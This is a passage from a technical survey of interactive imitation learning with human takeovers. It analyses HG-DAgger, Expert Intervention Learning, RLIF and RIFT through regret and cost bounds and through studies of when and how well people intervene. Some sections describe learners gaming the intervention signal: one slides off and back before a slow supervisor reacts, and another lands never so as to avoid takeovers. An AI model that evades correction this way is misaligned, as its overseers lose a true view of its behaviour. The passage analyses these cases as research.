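| Xue and colleagues, Theorems 3.4 and A.4 | The loss of return from the learner's action | Bounded | Bounded, with an added term for disagreement at takeovers |
| Xue, An and Yan, Theorems 3.1 and 3.2 | A learned estimate of long-term value | Bounded | Bounded, if the optimal learner no longer triggers the gate |
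| Conditional bound | Anything except future chance events | Relay bounded by $\delta T+uM$ | Bounded, with $pT$ added |

### Fixed rules and a changing learner

A gate that suits an early learner may not suit a later one. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) illustrates this with a rule that calls the expert whenever the learner's actions vary by more than a fixed amount. In one simulated drive, the car ahead turned suddenly and the rule did not call the expert, although the human expert judged a takeover necessary. In another, with a more proficient learner, the rule called the expert on a curve that the learner could handle. In terms of the conditional bound, the same threshold raised $M$ early in training and $p$ late.

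The replacement rule learns from the expert's corrections which learner actions the expert would reject. The takeover rate alone poorly predicted how well the learner drove. With a neural network as the expert and 2,000 expert steps for each method, the expert drove 24% of the steps under the new rule and 21% under ThriftyDAgger, an older uncertainty-based rule. The learner trained with the new rule then completed 82% of test drives, compared with 58% for the one trained with ThriftyDAgger.

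Cai and colleagues set their threshold so that the gate calls the expert in the 5% of recorded learner states with the highest scores. This quota keeps supplying labels, but the gate will usually keep firing however good the learner is, so a run without takeovers can't serve as evidence that the learner is good. Cai and colleagues also cite Peng and colleagues, among others, for the claim that a learner can recover the expert's policy if the expert hands back control only when the two nearly agree. The 2021 theorem described above does not establish this, because its bound applies to the car with the expert assisting.

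*Optimizing What Policies Learn From* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses a regret analysis to study how much a fixed rule can lose over a long training run. Its setting is only analogous to human-gated imitation learning. Zhang, Mao and colleagues train language models by reinforcement learning, and "intervention" means generating extra continuations from a chosen point in the model's own attempts at a task. No expert takes over. The gain from an intervention is the increase in reward variance it produces within a group of attempts. They call this gain "recoverability", and it is unrelated to the constant $u$.

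At each of $K$ training steps, regret grows by the gain of the best available intervention minus the gain of the chosen one. If a rule's choices stay worse by some fixed amount on a fixed share of the steps, its regret is of order $K$. This follows almost directly from the definition, but not every fixed rule meets the condition. The paper argues only that existing rules are prone to such poor choices, because the best choice shifts as the model learns and a fixed rule can't adapt.

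A rule that can choose how many continuations to generate, but not how exploratory they should be, may miss gains that it cannot recover by tuning the number. Zhang and colleagues do not call this linear regret, but it becomes linear if the missed gain stays above some positive constant on a fixed share of steps.

For a controller that learns from outcomes, their Theorem 3.1 gives regret of at most

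$$\tilde O\left(\sqrt{K|\mathcal{B}|}+D_K+A_K\right),$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of available interventions, $D_K$ is the total drift in their gains as the model changes, and $A_K$ is the total error from the controller's limited ability to represent those gains. The theorem requires a finite $\mathcal{B}$, bounded gains and enough exploration, and regret grows more slowly than $K$ only if $D_K+A_K$ does too. Suppose that $\mathcal{B}$ has 12 options, that the hidden factors are 1 and that the last two terms vanish. The learned controller's bound is then about 350 after 10,000 steps and 1,100 after 100,000. A fixed rule that loses 0.1 on a fifth of the steps has lost 200 and 2,000, so the guarantee for learning pays off only in the longer run.

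None of this bounds $\delta$, $M$ or $p$, because regret compares the controller with the best choice in $\mathcal{B}$, not with the expert. The exploration condition matters most for takeovers, because a controller observes the outcome only of the choice it made. If a gate never fires in some state, the data can't show whether it should have. It would have to fire there at random occasionally, which raises $p$. Researchers who train a gate this way would have to switch off the random takeovers before counting takeover-free episodes.

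## Do real operators gate the way the theory needs?

Operators mostly don't gate this way. The bound in $\delta$, $M$, $u$ and $p$ is useful only if the person stops nearly every costly action and seldom has to step in. Supervisors tend to wait until the robot has lost progress on the task, and they steer worse after a takeover than when they demonstrate the task from the start. However, people give poor labels when they label a robot's states without controlling it, so DAgger's assumptions fail with people too.

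### Takeovers follow a loss of progress

The most detailed data come from Teegavarapu and colleagues. Eight people who already knew how to operate a robot remotely each supervised a simulated arm on three manipulation tasks. The arm was trained by reinforcement learning while they watched, and they could take over at any moment with a 3D mouse. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps, including about 40,000 steps of human correction.

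To judge these decisions, the researchers trained a reference policy and a value function $V$ for each task. The only reward comes at the goal, and each step of delay multiplies it by $\lambda=0.99$. So $V(s)$ is roughly $0.99^d$, where $d$ is the number of steps the reference policy needs to reach the goal from state $s$.

Simulated supervisors often react to a single bad action. To test whether people do too, the researchers compared the value of the learner's action with that of the reference policy's action in each state. The ratio was almost the same whether or not people took over. The change in value over the preceding steps, $V(s_t)-V(s_{t-k})$, did differ, because takeovers came after plateaus or drops. This held for every participant and every task.

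An action that only wastes a step lowers the value by 1%, so a robot can waste ten steps without taking any action that looks bad by itself. Participants stepped in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If they were instructed to do this, the protocol may also have favoured the finding.

Teegavarapu and colleagues then built a simulated supervisor that is more likely to take over when the value has changed by less than some threshold over $k$ steps. The best fit to the human data was $k=9$ with a threshold of $-0.158$. Because the threshold is negative, the value must fall, not just stall, to make a takeover more likely. If values lie between 0 and 1, a fall of 0.158 means the robot is at least 17 steps further from the goal than nine steps earlier. That suggests something like a dropped object, although errors in the learned values could also produce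 such a fall.

The table compares this supervisor's predictions with what people did in data held back from the fitting.

| Simulated gate | Share of predicted takeovers that people made | Share of people's takeovers that it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Reacts to a single bad action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Reacts to lost progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |

Lost progress is the best of the three predictors, but it is still weak. More than four out of five predicted takeovers did not happen.

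The researchers also tested whether their simulated supervisor would lead to the same conclusions as real people. Four participants supervised the training of six algorithms on two tasks, for a total of 48 runs, and the researchers ranked the algorithms by final success. The progress-based supervisor produced the same ranking as the participants (rank correlation 1.0), which a random ordering would do once in 720 tries. But there were only four participants, two of the six algorithms are versions of the researchers' own method, and a simulated supervisor can get the ranking right without intervening at the right times. The supervisor that reacts to a single bad action favoured HG-DAgger more than real people did, so experiments that rely on it may overstate how well human-gated imitation works.

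### Gates with a memory

Kelly and colleagues define their gate by a set of permitted states, and the person drives whenever the state is outside that set. Suppose a gripper hovers in the same position from step 20 to step 28, and the person takes over only at step 28. No permitted set can describe this gate, because the same state would have to be inside the set at step 20 and outside it at step 28.

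Teegavarapu and colleagues did not compare their supervisor with one that looks only at the current state, so their evidence against permitted sets is indirect. If they are right, the bounds of Xue and colleagues do not apply to people as stated, because those bounds assume that the gate depends only on the current state. Treating the last ten states as a single state fixes this. The four-term inequality and the conditional bound need no change, since both let the gate depend on the full history so far.

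A gate with a memory can even have a theoretical advantage, because it can catch small losses that add up. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, model a person who keeps a running total of the learner's errors over the last $w$ steps and takes over when the total exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Suppose that the person's total correctly adds up the extra costs $A_t$, and that no action is better than the expert's, so that $A_t$ is never negative. Then, until the takeover, no $w$ consecutive steps cost more than $\tau$ in total. An episode divides into at most $\lceil T/w\rceil$ blocks of that length, and the action that triggers the takeover adds at most $u$. The same relay argument as before gives

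$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+\left\lceil\frac{T}{w}\right\rceil\tau+up+pT.$$

This bound does not come from a published paper. For the 100-step drive with $w=30$, $\tau=1$, $u=10$ and $p=0.05$, it allows at most $4+0.5+5=9.5$ extra steps off the road. If the driver is distracted and $\tau$ rises to 3, the bound rises to 17.5. Zhu and colleagues assume that $\tau$ rises as the learner improves, because people come to trust it. They simulated supervisors that follow such a schedule but did not measure whether people do.

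### How late the takeover comes

Zhu and colleagues observed unprompted delays when human experts supervised simulated cars. Sometimes the expert did not react in time. At other times the expert waited to see whether a drifting car would recover, and in some of these cases took control too late to prevent a crash. The experts rated each delay on a four-level scale, from a minor mistake to a crash that had happened or that they could not prevent, so the study contains no reaction times.

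In *Robot Learning on the Job*, Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023) report that their operator took about 2 seconds on average, or about 15 robot actions, to react to a robot arm's mistake. The figure comes from informal observation, and only one operator worked on each task, but it is close to the 1.5 seconds assumed in *ValueFormer*. Liu and colleagues give the robot's own actions in those 15 steps zero weight in training so that the learner does not copy them. HG-DAgger leaves these steps unlabelled, although they may include the mistake itself.

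In the conditional bound, delay increases $M$. Suppose the learner makes a serious error in one episode out of twenty and then keeps making errors until someone takes over. The table treats three estimates of the delay as step counts for the car, again with $u=10$, $\delta=0.01$ and $p=0.05$.

| Steps from first error to takeover | Where the number comes from | $M$ | $uM$ | Bound on extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
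| 0 | An ideal gate | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 9 | The window that best fitted the eight participants | 0.45 | 4.5 | 10.5 |
| 15 | The reaction time in Liu and colleagues | 0.75 | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| 30 | The longer window that Zhu and colleagues tried | 1.5 | 15 | 21 |

The last row is probably too pessimistic. Zhu and colleagues trained a learner to avoid the actions in all 30 steps before each takeover, and it did badly. They suspect that the window contains both good and bad actions, in which case $M$ is smaller than the window's length implies.

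The table is too optimistic in another respect, because it keeps $u$ at 10. The constant $u$ has to cover every state the learner reaches under supervision. A driver who takes over late lets the car get close to a tree, where one more wrong action may be impossible to recover from, and there $u$ can be as large as the number of steps left in the episode. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where the expert cannot quickly recognise danger and react.

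Waiting adds little to the bound if the learner recovers by itself, because a few missed errors add less than a takeover. But delay can hurt training. Zhu and colleagues tested this on a simulated humanoid task that is too hard for people to control, so a scripted expert took over after a short, medium or long delay. They trained HG-DAgger on equal amounts of expert data from each delay. The average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones, and episodes ended early about three times as often with long delays as with short ones. However, later takeovers helped on the drawer task of Zhao and colleagues.

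### What a person expects the robot to do

A supervisor usually has to decide before seeing the robot's next action. Korkmaz and Bıyık build this into their model of takeovers. If the person would choose action $a$ in state $s$, the probability of a takeover is

$$\Phi\Big(Q(s,a)-\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\left[Q(s,a')\right]-c\Big),$$

where $Q$ is the value of an action, $\tilde\pi$ is the person's idea of what the robot will do, $c$ is the effort of taking over, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. The difference between the first two terms is how much better the person's action is than the one they expect from the robot. A robot arm moving fast towards a glass jar at the edge of a worktop is more likely to provoke a takeover than one moving towards a plastic jar, because the expected loss is larger.

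In this model, the effort $c$ acts roughly like the gate tolerance $\delta$, with two differences that both increase $M$. The threshold is soft, so the person still lets the action pass 16% of the time when the expected loss exceeds $c$ by one unit. The gate also responds to the action the person expects rather than the actual one. If a robot makes an error with a loss of 10 in one of every twenty attempts, the expected loss is 0.5, and with $c=1$ the person takes over 31% of the time, whether or not this is the bad attempt. A person who wrongly believes that the robot has learned the task expects no loss and takes over only 16% of the time.

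Korkmaz and Bıyık tested the model with ten participants, who supervised a real arm as it learned to push an octagonal block through a matching hole. Each person first watched three attempts by the initial policy. The model predicted takeovers better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds, and better than a rule that always predicts no takeover. That rule was easy to beat, though, because it was wrong whenever people intervened, which was about 30–40% of the time. So $p$ must have been high, and the conditional bound is almost uninformative about these early learners.

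They acknowledge two weaknesses in the model. It depends only on the current state, so it cannot represent a person who waits to see whether the robot recovers. It also assumes that people's expectations of the robot are accurate. Teegavarapu and colleagues did not include it among the gates they compared, so it is unclear how well it would predict their participants' takeovers relative to those gates.

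### Corrections are worse than demonstrations

DAgger's proof and the conditional bound both assume the expert always follows one policy $\pi^*$. Data from Teegavarapu and colleagues suggest that people act less well during takeovers than in ordinary demonstrations. The researchers score an action by dividing the number of steps to the goal after taking it by the number after the reference policy's action, assuming the reference policy acts from then on. A score of 1 is ideal, and the average was 1.91 for demonstrations and 3.16 for takeovers.

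They also scored whole takeovers. In 83.0% of them, the robot approached the goal more slowly than it would have under the reference policy, and in 30.1% it ended up further away. Depending on the participant, 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections were better than the action the learner would have taken.

A few actions near the goal can dominate the average score, because an action that adds two steps scores 3 when the goal is one step away but 1.02 when it is 100 steps away. The scores also depend on value functions that the researchers trained themselves, and a slow, careful approach counts as a bad one. Takeovers begin in awkward positions where anyone might do worse, so the gap between 1.91 and 3.16 does not prove that the same person would act differently in the same state.

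If people simply find those positions harder, the label is still their true choice, but $u$ increases. If recoveries take 1.65 times as long, which is the ratio of the two scores, $u$ would rise from 10 to about 16.5. If people instead act differently right after taking the controls, perhaps because they are still working out what the robot was doing, the assumption fails. The bound then holds only relative to how the person acts during rescues, which may be much worse than how they act during demonstrations.

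The same data show a third mismatch. At the end of training, the learner's preferred action in the correction states was worth at least as much as the human's, although both succeeded about 70–80% of the time. The researchers attribute this to different ways of doing the task, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. Their learner also learned from a reward, so it could abandon the human's approach. An HG-DAgger learner has only the labels, and its hindsight loss $\epsilon^g_N$ stays high if those labels mix the two grasps.

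Poor corrections hurt some learning methods more than others. Teegavarapu and colleagues varied the skill of simulated supervisors. With perfect supervisors, HG-DAgger was competitive with methods that also learn from reward, but it fell behind as the supervisors got worse.

### Labels given without control

Kelly and colleagues argue for gating because people label badly without full control. They noticed that DAgger's learning became unstable in later rounds, when the learner was in control more often, and suggested that worsening labels were the cause, but they did not measure label quality.

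In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016), ten students taught a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster. Each gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller, then added 40 more examples in each of two conditions, whose order varied. In one, they gave further demonstrations. In the other, they watched half-speed videos of the learner's attempts and used a mouse to mark what it should have done, as DAgger requires. The policies trained on demonstrations alone succeeded in about 60% of tests, and those trained partly on the marked videos succeeded in about 40%.

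Afterwards, five of the students gave five new demonstrations each and then tried to reproduce their own actions in the labelling program. The correlation between the demonstrated actions and the labels was 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for forward and backward movement, which means they shared 36% and 5% of their variation (the squared correlations). Since the person and the states were the same both times, this directly tests whether the labels are the expert's true choices, and they clearly were not. Part of the disagreement may come from the switch from a game controller to a mouse.

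Poor labels may not explain the whole gap in success. Laskey and colleagues simulated a point mass that is four times heavier in one region than in another, with a perfect expert. DAgger's rollouts entered both regions, and no single linear policy could fit the expert's actions in both. Demonstrations stayed in one region, so cloning succeeded. DAgger may have had a similar problem on their robot arm, because early learners pushed the objects into positions that needed complicated recoveries.

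Random labelling errors also do less harm than consistent ones. In simulated grid worlds, Laskey and colleagues replaced the expert's label with a random one 30% of the time, and both cloning and DAgger still reached the expert's performance when given more data. But if a driver's labels always come two steps late, the learner can match them perfectly and still turn late at every bend.

People's errors seem to be consistent. In *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings*, Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay (2021) asked 34 people to turn a steering wheel while watching recorded drives that did not respond to it. Some turned too far and others not far enough, and some turned late and others early. A network that learned each person's habits brought the labels 63% closer to the ideal ones on a drive it had not trained on, which it could not have done if the errors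 were random. However, the ideal labels came from a path planner, not from the same people driving, so the study shows that the labels were poor but not that taking control would have improved them.

None of these experiments compares takeover labels with retrospective labels from the same person in the same states, a comparison that would settle which method gives better data. Whatever the result, takeovers have the advantage that the person's corrections move the robot, so researchers can record how well the person did and estimate the standard the learner is copying. With DAgger, nobody drives the way the labels prescribe, so the standard in its bound goes untested.

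## Can the timing of takeovers be used to win a guarantee back?

The timing of takeovers can partly restore a guarantee. Human-gated imitation learns only from what the person does during a takeover, but two other methods also use when the person takes over and when they stay out. Expert Intervention Learning has a bound of the same form as DAgger's, but on a different loss, which reflects whether the person tolerates the learner's driving rather than whether the learner acts like the expert. RLIF (reinforcement learning from intervention feedback) treats takeovers as negative reward, and its bound covers only a learner that already provokes as few takeovers as possible. Both methods assume that a person who doesn't take over approves of what the learner is doing.

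### Silence as a label

Spencer and colleagues first published Expert Intervention Learning in 2020. They assume that the person has in mind a region $\mathcal{G}$ of state-action pairs that are "good enough". The person leaves the learner alone while it stays in $\mathcal{G}$, even if they would have steered differently. They take over as soon as the learner leaves and drive back into the region. Kelly and colleagues' permitted set contains only states, whereas $\mathcal{G}$ also depends on the action. A car near the verge can therefore be inside $\mathcal{G}$ if it steers towards the middle of the road and outside if it steers the other way.

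Under this model, every step that the learner drives up to the takeover gives information about $\mathcal{G}$. The method stores this information in a score function $Q_\theta(s,a)$ with parameters $\theta$. A high score marks an undesirable action, and the learner always picks the action with the lowest score. The scores only have to satisfy constraints relative to a threshold $B$, whose exact value is unimportant, and don't have to predict future cost. For the 100-step drive with a takeover from step 61 to step 72, the constraints are as follows.

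| Steps | Who drives | Label | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–45 | Learner | Good enough | $Q_\theta(s,a)\le B$ |
| 46–60 | Learner | Bad | $Q_\theta(s,a)>B$ |
| 61–72 | Person | Takeover | $Q_\theta(s,a)<Q_\theta(s,a')$ for every other action $a'$ |

HG-DAgger would use only the last row. The 15 bad steps match the setting Spencer and colleagues used on their small car, which planned 15 steps ahead and typically planned towards a bad state for about that long before entering it. One can also mark the start of a takeover as bad, since the person begins in a poor position, but Spencer and colleagues found this unnecessary with a skilled driver.

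The 15-step window does not fit the interaction model. If the person takes over as soon as the learner leaves $\mathcal{G}$, at most the last step before the takeover can be outside $\mathcal{G}$. Marking all 15 steps as bad allows for trouble that starts earlier, but it overrides the person's choice not to intervene during the first 14.

### The reduction to online learning

The number of violated constraints is not a convex function of $\theta$, so Spencer and colleagues replace it with hinge losses. These are zero while a constraint holds and grow in proportion to the violation:

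$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{good enough:}\quad & \max(0,\,Q_\theta(s,a)-B)\\
\text{bad:}\quad & \max(0,\,B-Q_\theta(s,a))\\
\text{takeover:}\quad & \textstyle\sum_{a'}\max(0,\,Q_\theta(s,a)-Q_\theta(s,a'))
\end{aligned}
$$

The losses for good and bad pairs together form the timing loss $\ell_B$, and the loss for takeover pairs is the copying loss $\ell_C$. Training minimises $\ell_B+\omega\ell_C$, where $\omega$ is a weight, on the data from all rounds, so it is again Follow-the-Leader.

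For the analysis, each episode ends at the first takeover. The learner therefore drives every step that the timing loss counts, and the proof needs no term for a shift in states. Let $d_\theta$ be the distribution of state-action pairs that the learner with parameters $\theta$ visits in these shortened episodes. Theorem 1 states that some $\hat\theta$ in the training sequence satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_{\hat\theta}}\left[\ell(s,a,\hat\theta)\right]\le\epsilon_N+\gamma_N,$$

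with the hindsight loss $\epsilon_N$ and the average regret $\gamma_N$ computed for this loss. The proof compares the best learner with the average one, as DAgger's does.

Corollary 1 applies the theorem to the timing loss alone, so it needs no corrections, and an emergency stop button would supply enough data. Corollary 2 is the guarantee about recoveries that covers HG-DAgger. Corollary 3 applies the theorem to the combined loss, which is then at most $\epsilon_N+\gamma_N$. Neither part of that loss can be negative, so the timing loss is also at most $\epsilon_N+\gamma_N$, and the copying loss is at most $(\epsilon_N+\gamma_N)/\omega$.

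The paper's appendix also claims that the regret on each part of the loss vanishes separately, but this does not follow. If the timing labels and the corrections favour different scores, minimising the sum of the two parts can leave each one permanently higher than if it were minimised alone.

The theorem requires $\gamma_N$ to tend to zero. To ensure this, Spencer and colleagues assume that $Q_\theta$ is convex in $\theta$, but convexity is not enough. The loss for bad pairs contains $-Q_\theta$, so both losses are convex only if $Q_\theta$ is linear in $\theta$, as it was in their car experiment. The hinge losses are also not strongly convex, so the fast regret rate requires an extra penalty on the size of $\theta$.

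### From a low loss to staying in the region

If $Q_\theta$ equals $B$ for every state-action pair, all three hinge losses are zero and every action gets the same score. The theorem as printed therefore allows a learner that picks its actions arbitrarily. With a linear score function and $B=0$, as in the experiments, this solution is $\theta=0$, which a penalty on the size of $\theta$ favours. Training there started from other parameters and the car learned to avoid collisions, so this problem did no visible harm.

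Adding a margin closes this gap. If good pairs must score at most $B-1$ and bad pairs at least $B+1$, every pair on the wrong side of $B$ adds at least 1 to the loss. So if $e$ is the bound $\epsilon_N+\gamma_N$ on this modified timing loss, the share of the learner's steps with a score on the wrong side of $B$ is at most $e$.

The learner can still take a bad action that is scored correctly, because a bad pair adds no loss once it scores well above $B$. The learner picks the lowest score available, so it takes an action scored as bad only in states where *every* action scores above $B$. Let $D$ be the share of its steps in such states. The share of steps outside $\mathcal{G}$ is then at most $e+D$. Engineers can compute $D$ from the scores without any labels, but nothing in the training forces it towards zero.

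An episode contains a takeover only if at least one of its $T$ steps leaves $\mathcal{G}$, so the takeover probability $p$ is at most $T(e+D)$. If every pair in $\mathcal{G}$ has an extra cost of at most $\delta$, and the person stops the learner as it leaves, there are no missed errors. The conditional bound from the earlier analysis becomes

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+\delta T+T^2(e+D).$$

The derivation from the margin onwards is elementary and does not come from a published paper. It connects training to rare takeovers, which the conditional bound does not do. For the 100-step drive with $\delta=0.01$, $e=0.0005$ and $D=0$, the bound is $1+5=6$ extra steps off the road. For a drive twice as long, it is $2+20=22$.

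The bound is again quadratic in the horizon because training provides no information about how the learner drives after it has left the region and come back on its own. The bound for cloning is also quadratic, but here the error rate is measured on the learner's own states. Like the conditional bound, this one does not count harmless disagreement.

The guarantee therefore depends on a convex loss, on ending each episode at the takeover, and on a person who takes over as soon as the learner leaves $\mathcal{G}$ and lets it continue only when its behavior is good enough. The person's consistency affects the size of the bound most. If one label in a hundred contradicts the other labels for the same pair, $e$ can't fall below 0.01, and the bound on $p$ for a 100-step drive is 1 or more.

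### Takeovers as negative reward

RLIF, by Luo and colleagues, drops the score constraints and uses reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to maximize its total reward over an episode. The step just before a takeover gets a reward of $-1$, and every other step gets 0. The learner trains on both its own steps and the person's, but it doesn't copy the person. Someone who brakes hard just before a collision gives a poor example of driving but a useful signal that the preceding steps were bad.

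Their theory separates the policy that the person drives with, $\pi^*$, from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ that they judge by. Assumption 6.1 then has three parts:

- When the learner's action is worse than the judge's by more than $\delta$, the person takes over with a probability $\nu$ above one half. After any other action, they take over with probability $1-\nu$.
- The reference policy would not itself provoke takeovers beyond these false alarms.
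- Neither would the person's own driving.

Here $\delta$ is the gate tolerance, measured as a loss of value under the reference policy. The proof uses a slightly stricter gate that also compares values under the person's own policy.

Let $\tilde\pi$ be a learner that *maximises* the intervention reward, let $V$ be the expected discounted return in the real task, and let $\lambda$ be the discount factor. Theorem 6.3, rearranged, states that

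$$V_{\tilde\pi}\ge\max\{V_{\pi_{\text{ref}}},V_{\pi^*}\}-\frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\lambda}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the larger of two shares of the learner's own states: the share in which it acts differently from the person, and the share in which it acts differently from the reference policy. Such a learner never takes an action that the gate is meant to reject, so each differing step loses at most $\delta$. Adding up these losses as in Theorem 2.2 gives the result. The printed proof bounds the absolute difference in return. That bound can fail when the learner is much better than the reference policy, but the theorem only needs to limit how much worse the learner can be.

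Since $1/(1-\lambda)$ acts as the horizon and $\epsilon$ is at most 1, the allowance is at most $\delta T$. This is the conditional bound with no missed errors and no takeovers, measured against the better of the two policies.

Corollary 6.4 is the same result without a separate reference policy:

$$V_{\tilde\pi}\ge V_{\pi^*}-\frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\lambda}.$$

Luo and colleagues call this the suboptimality gap of DAgger and conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger. However, $\tilde\pi$ in the corollary is the policy that maximises the intervention reward. A supervised learner that copies takeover labels does not necessarily maximise that reward, as in the example of the car that keeps sliding to the edge of the road. The corollary also does not bound $\epsilon$, and takeover labels do not measure it. The two results compare one kind of learner with and without a second judge, and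 neither is a guarantee for DAgger or HG-DAgger.

The second judge also helps less than it seems to. Luo and colleagues want to cover people who recognise bad driving better than they drive. But if the person's own driving never triggers the gate, each of their actions is at most $\delta$ worse than the reference policy's, so their return is at most $\delta/(1-\lambda)$ below the reference's. With $\delta=0.01$ and $\lambda=0.99$, that is 1 point on a scale from 0 to 100. When the learner differs from either policy in nearly every state, $\epsilon$ is close to 1, and the theorem guarantees no more than the person's own return. In simulation, RLIF learners did surpass much weaker experts, but this theorem doesn't explain why.

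Real training also stops short of the maximum. Suppose that the learner's expected intervention return, with 1 for each step without a takeover, falls short of the best possible by $\eta$. Each rejected action lowers the chance of a takeover-free step from $\nu$ to $1-\nu$, so the learner takes at most $\eta/(2\nu-1)$ rejected actions per episode, counting later ones at a discount. If each costs at most $u$ when the reference policy drives afterwards, then

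$$V_{\hat\pi}\ge V_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}-\frac{\delta}{1-\lambda}-\frac{u\,\eta}{2\nu-1}.$$

This extension is not in the paper. If rejected actions are to stay within 0.05 per episode, training can fall short by at most 0.045 when $\nu=0.95$, but by only 0.005 when $\nu=0.55$. Training must therefore be far more accurate when the person's timing is erratic.

Luo and colleagues bound the number of samples needed to get close to the maximum. Their argument treats a fraction $\nu$ of the data (95% when $\nu=0.95$) as if the reference policy had collected it. Takeovers make up a much smaller share of the data once the learner improves, so the bound does not describe the later stages of training.

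### What replaces DAgger's assumptions

| DAgger's assumption | Expert Intervention Learning | RLIF |
|---|---|---|
| The expert labels every visited state | Silence means approval and a takeover means disapproval | In every state, takeovers are likelier after bad actions than after good ones |
| Expert control fades on a schedule | The analysis ends each episode at the first takeover | Not needed, since the theorem starts from a fully trained learner |
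| Labels are the expert's true choice | The person applies one fixed region; their steering matters only for the copying loss | The person's judgement is sound, and their own driving would pass it |
| The policy class can fit the labels | A linear score function separates good pairs from bad ones | Some policy in the class provokes only false alarms, and training finds it |
| Errors are recoverable | Not needed to stay in the region, but leaving it may cost the rest of the episode | Needed only when training falls short of the maximum |

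In Expert Intervention Learning, a needless takeover puts bad labels on good steps. RLIF tolerates random needless takeovers because good actions still earn more on average. But under RLIF's model with $\nu=0.95$, the person takes over needlessly at 5% of all steps, so 99% of 100-step episodes would contain at least one takeover, however good the learner was.

### When silence is mistaken

When the person lets an error pass, HG-DAgger collects no label for it. Expert Intervention Learning records the error as good enough, so the training data support it. RLIF gives it the same reward as a correct action.

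The sloping road with the states Centre, Off-centre and Edge shows the difference. As before, the cloned learner slides from Off-centre to Edge, and the person steers back only one state. A prompt person takes over as soon as the car reaches Edge, while a slow one waits until it has spent three steps in a row there.

| Method | Steps at Edge out of 100, after training with a prompt person | With a slow person |
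|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 50 | 50 |
| Expert Intervention Learning, one bad step per takeover | 0 | 50 |
| Expert Intervention Learning, four bad steps per takeover | 0 | 0 |
| RLIF | 0 | 0 or 50 |

When the person takes over promptly, timing solves the problem that takeover labels could not, because the last step before the takeover is "straight" at Off-centre and both methods penalise it. The zeros for Expert Intervention Learning assume that "steer back" does not start with an even worse score. If it did, every action would score above $B$. The example is also easy because it has only two actions, so ruling out one leaves the other. With more actions, a bad label does not show which of the others is right, and Spencer and colleagues' car chose among 64 manoeuvres.

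When the person is slow to take over, the learner slides to Edge, steers back at once and slides again. Its run looks perfect because it never stays at Edge long enough to trigger a takeover, but it spends half its time there. RLIF gives this policy the same reward as one that returns to Centre, so training may end with either. The outcome of Expert Intervention Learning depends on whether the first round's window of bad steps extends back past the three steps at Edge to the mistake at Off-centre.

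Choosing the window is hard because people's delays vary. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GAINS*, asked two operators to watch 100 videos of robot failures five times each and mark when they would step in. More than half of the marked moments differed by over 10 frames, a third of a second, between viewings. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds, or about 16 steps for the example car. Live takeovers could be more consistent, since operators may be less attentive when watching recordings.

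*Res-HIL* (2026) spreads the penalty over several steps before a takeover, penalising earlier steps less. This helps when the mistake happened a few steps before the takeover, but it can't penalise a learner that never provokes one.

Random lapses do less damage than consistent ones. In a tabular version of Expert Intervention Learning, where each state-action pair has its own score, the score settles on the side with more labels, so a bad action counts as good only if the person overlooks it most of the time. RLIF needs $\nu$ above one half in every state. If a driver regularly fails to notice drifting in fog, $\nu$ is below one half there, and the reward may favour drifting. RLIF's gate also reacts to single actions, whereas Teegavarapu and colleagues' participants reacted to lost progress.

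A gate's silence can also be accurate but too weak a signal to teach the task. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa trained a simulated spacecraft to land, with a gate that fired only when it descended too fast near the ground. The RLIF learner avoided takeovers by never landing. Its behaviour lies inside the region that this gate tolerates, so it would also satisfy Corollary 1. In the conditional bound, this failure would appear as a large tolerance $\delta$ or many missed errors $M$.

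Avoiding takeovers provably leaves only the policies with the lowest takeover rate, and how much this helps depends on the gate. If the gate fires at every departure from a deterministic optimal policy, only the optimal behaviour remains. If it fires only at one bad action in one state, many policies remain, including useless ones. RLIF's training algorithm also gives a small bonus for varied actions. As that bonus shrinks to zero, the learner ends up with the most varied behaviour among the remaining policies, whether or not it does the task.

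RIFT penalises departures from a prior policy, such as one cloned from demonstrations. The resulting policy can't provoke more takeovers than the prior, because the prior incurs no penalty and any policy that does must make up for it with fewer takeovers. This doesn't guarantee success at the task. In tests with simulated experts, RIFT's performance held up when takeovers came late, while RLIF's got worse. But when the prior had learned only from takeovers, RIFT barely changed the prior's success rate of nearly 50%. The demonstrations have to supply the information about the task that the gate leaves out.

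## Does newer theory still require labels on the learner's own states?

Newer theory does not always require these labels. When the policy class contains the expert and the actions are discrete, demonstrations alone can avoid a quadratic dependence on the horizon, and in general no interactive method needs fewer episodes. Labels on the learner's own states still have a provable advantage if one counts individual labels instead of episodes. They also remain necessary when no policy in the class can copy the expert and the demonstrations miss states that the learner reaches. The methods with guarantees use a known rule to choose which states to label, and a human gate does not provide one.

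### Cloning when the class contains the expert

The $T^2\epsilon$ bound takes the error rate $\epsilon$ as given and leaves open how fast it falls as demonstrations accumulate. Foster, Block and Misra study this in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*. Their learner minimises the log loss, which is the sum of $\ln(1/\pi(a\mid s))$ over the expert's recorded actions. Suppose that the expert is deterministic and belongs to a finite class $\Pi$, and that the total cost of an episode lies between 0 and $R$. Corollary 2.1 states that after $n$ demonstrations, with probability at least $1-\eta$,

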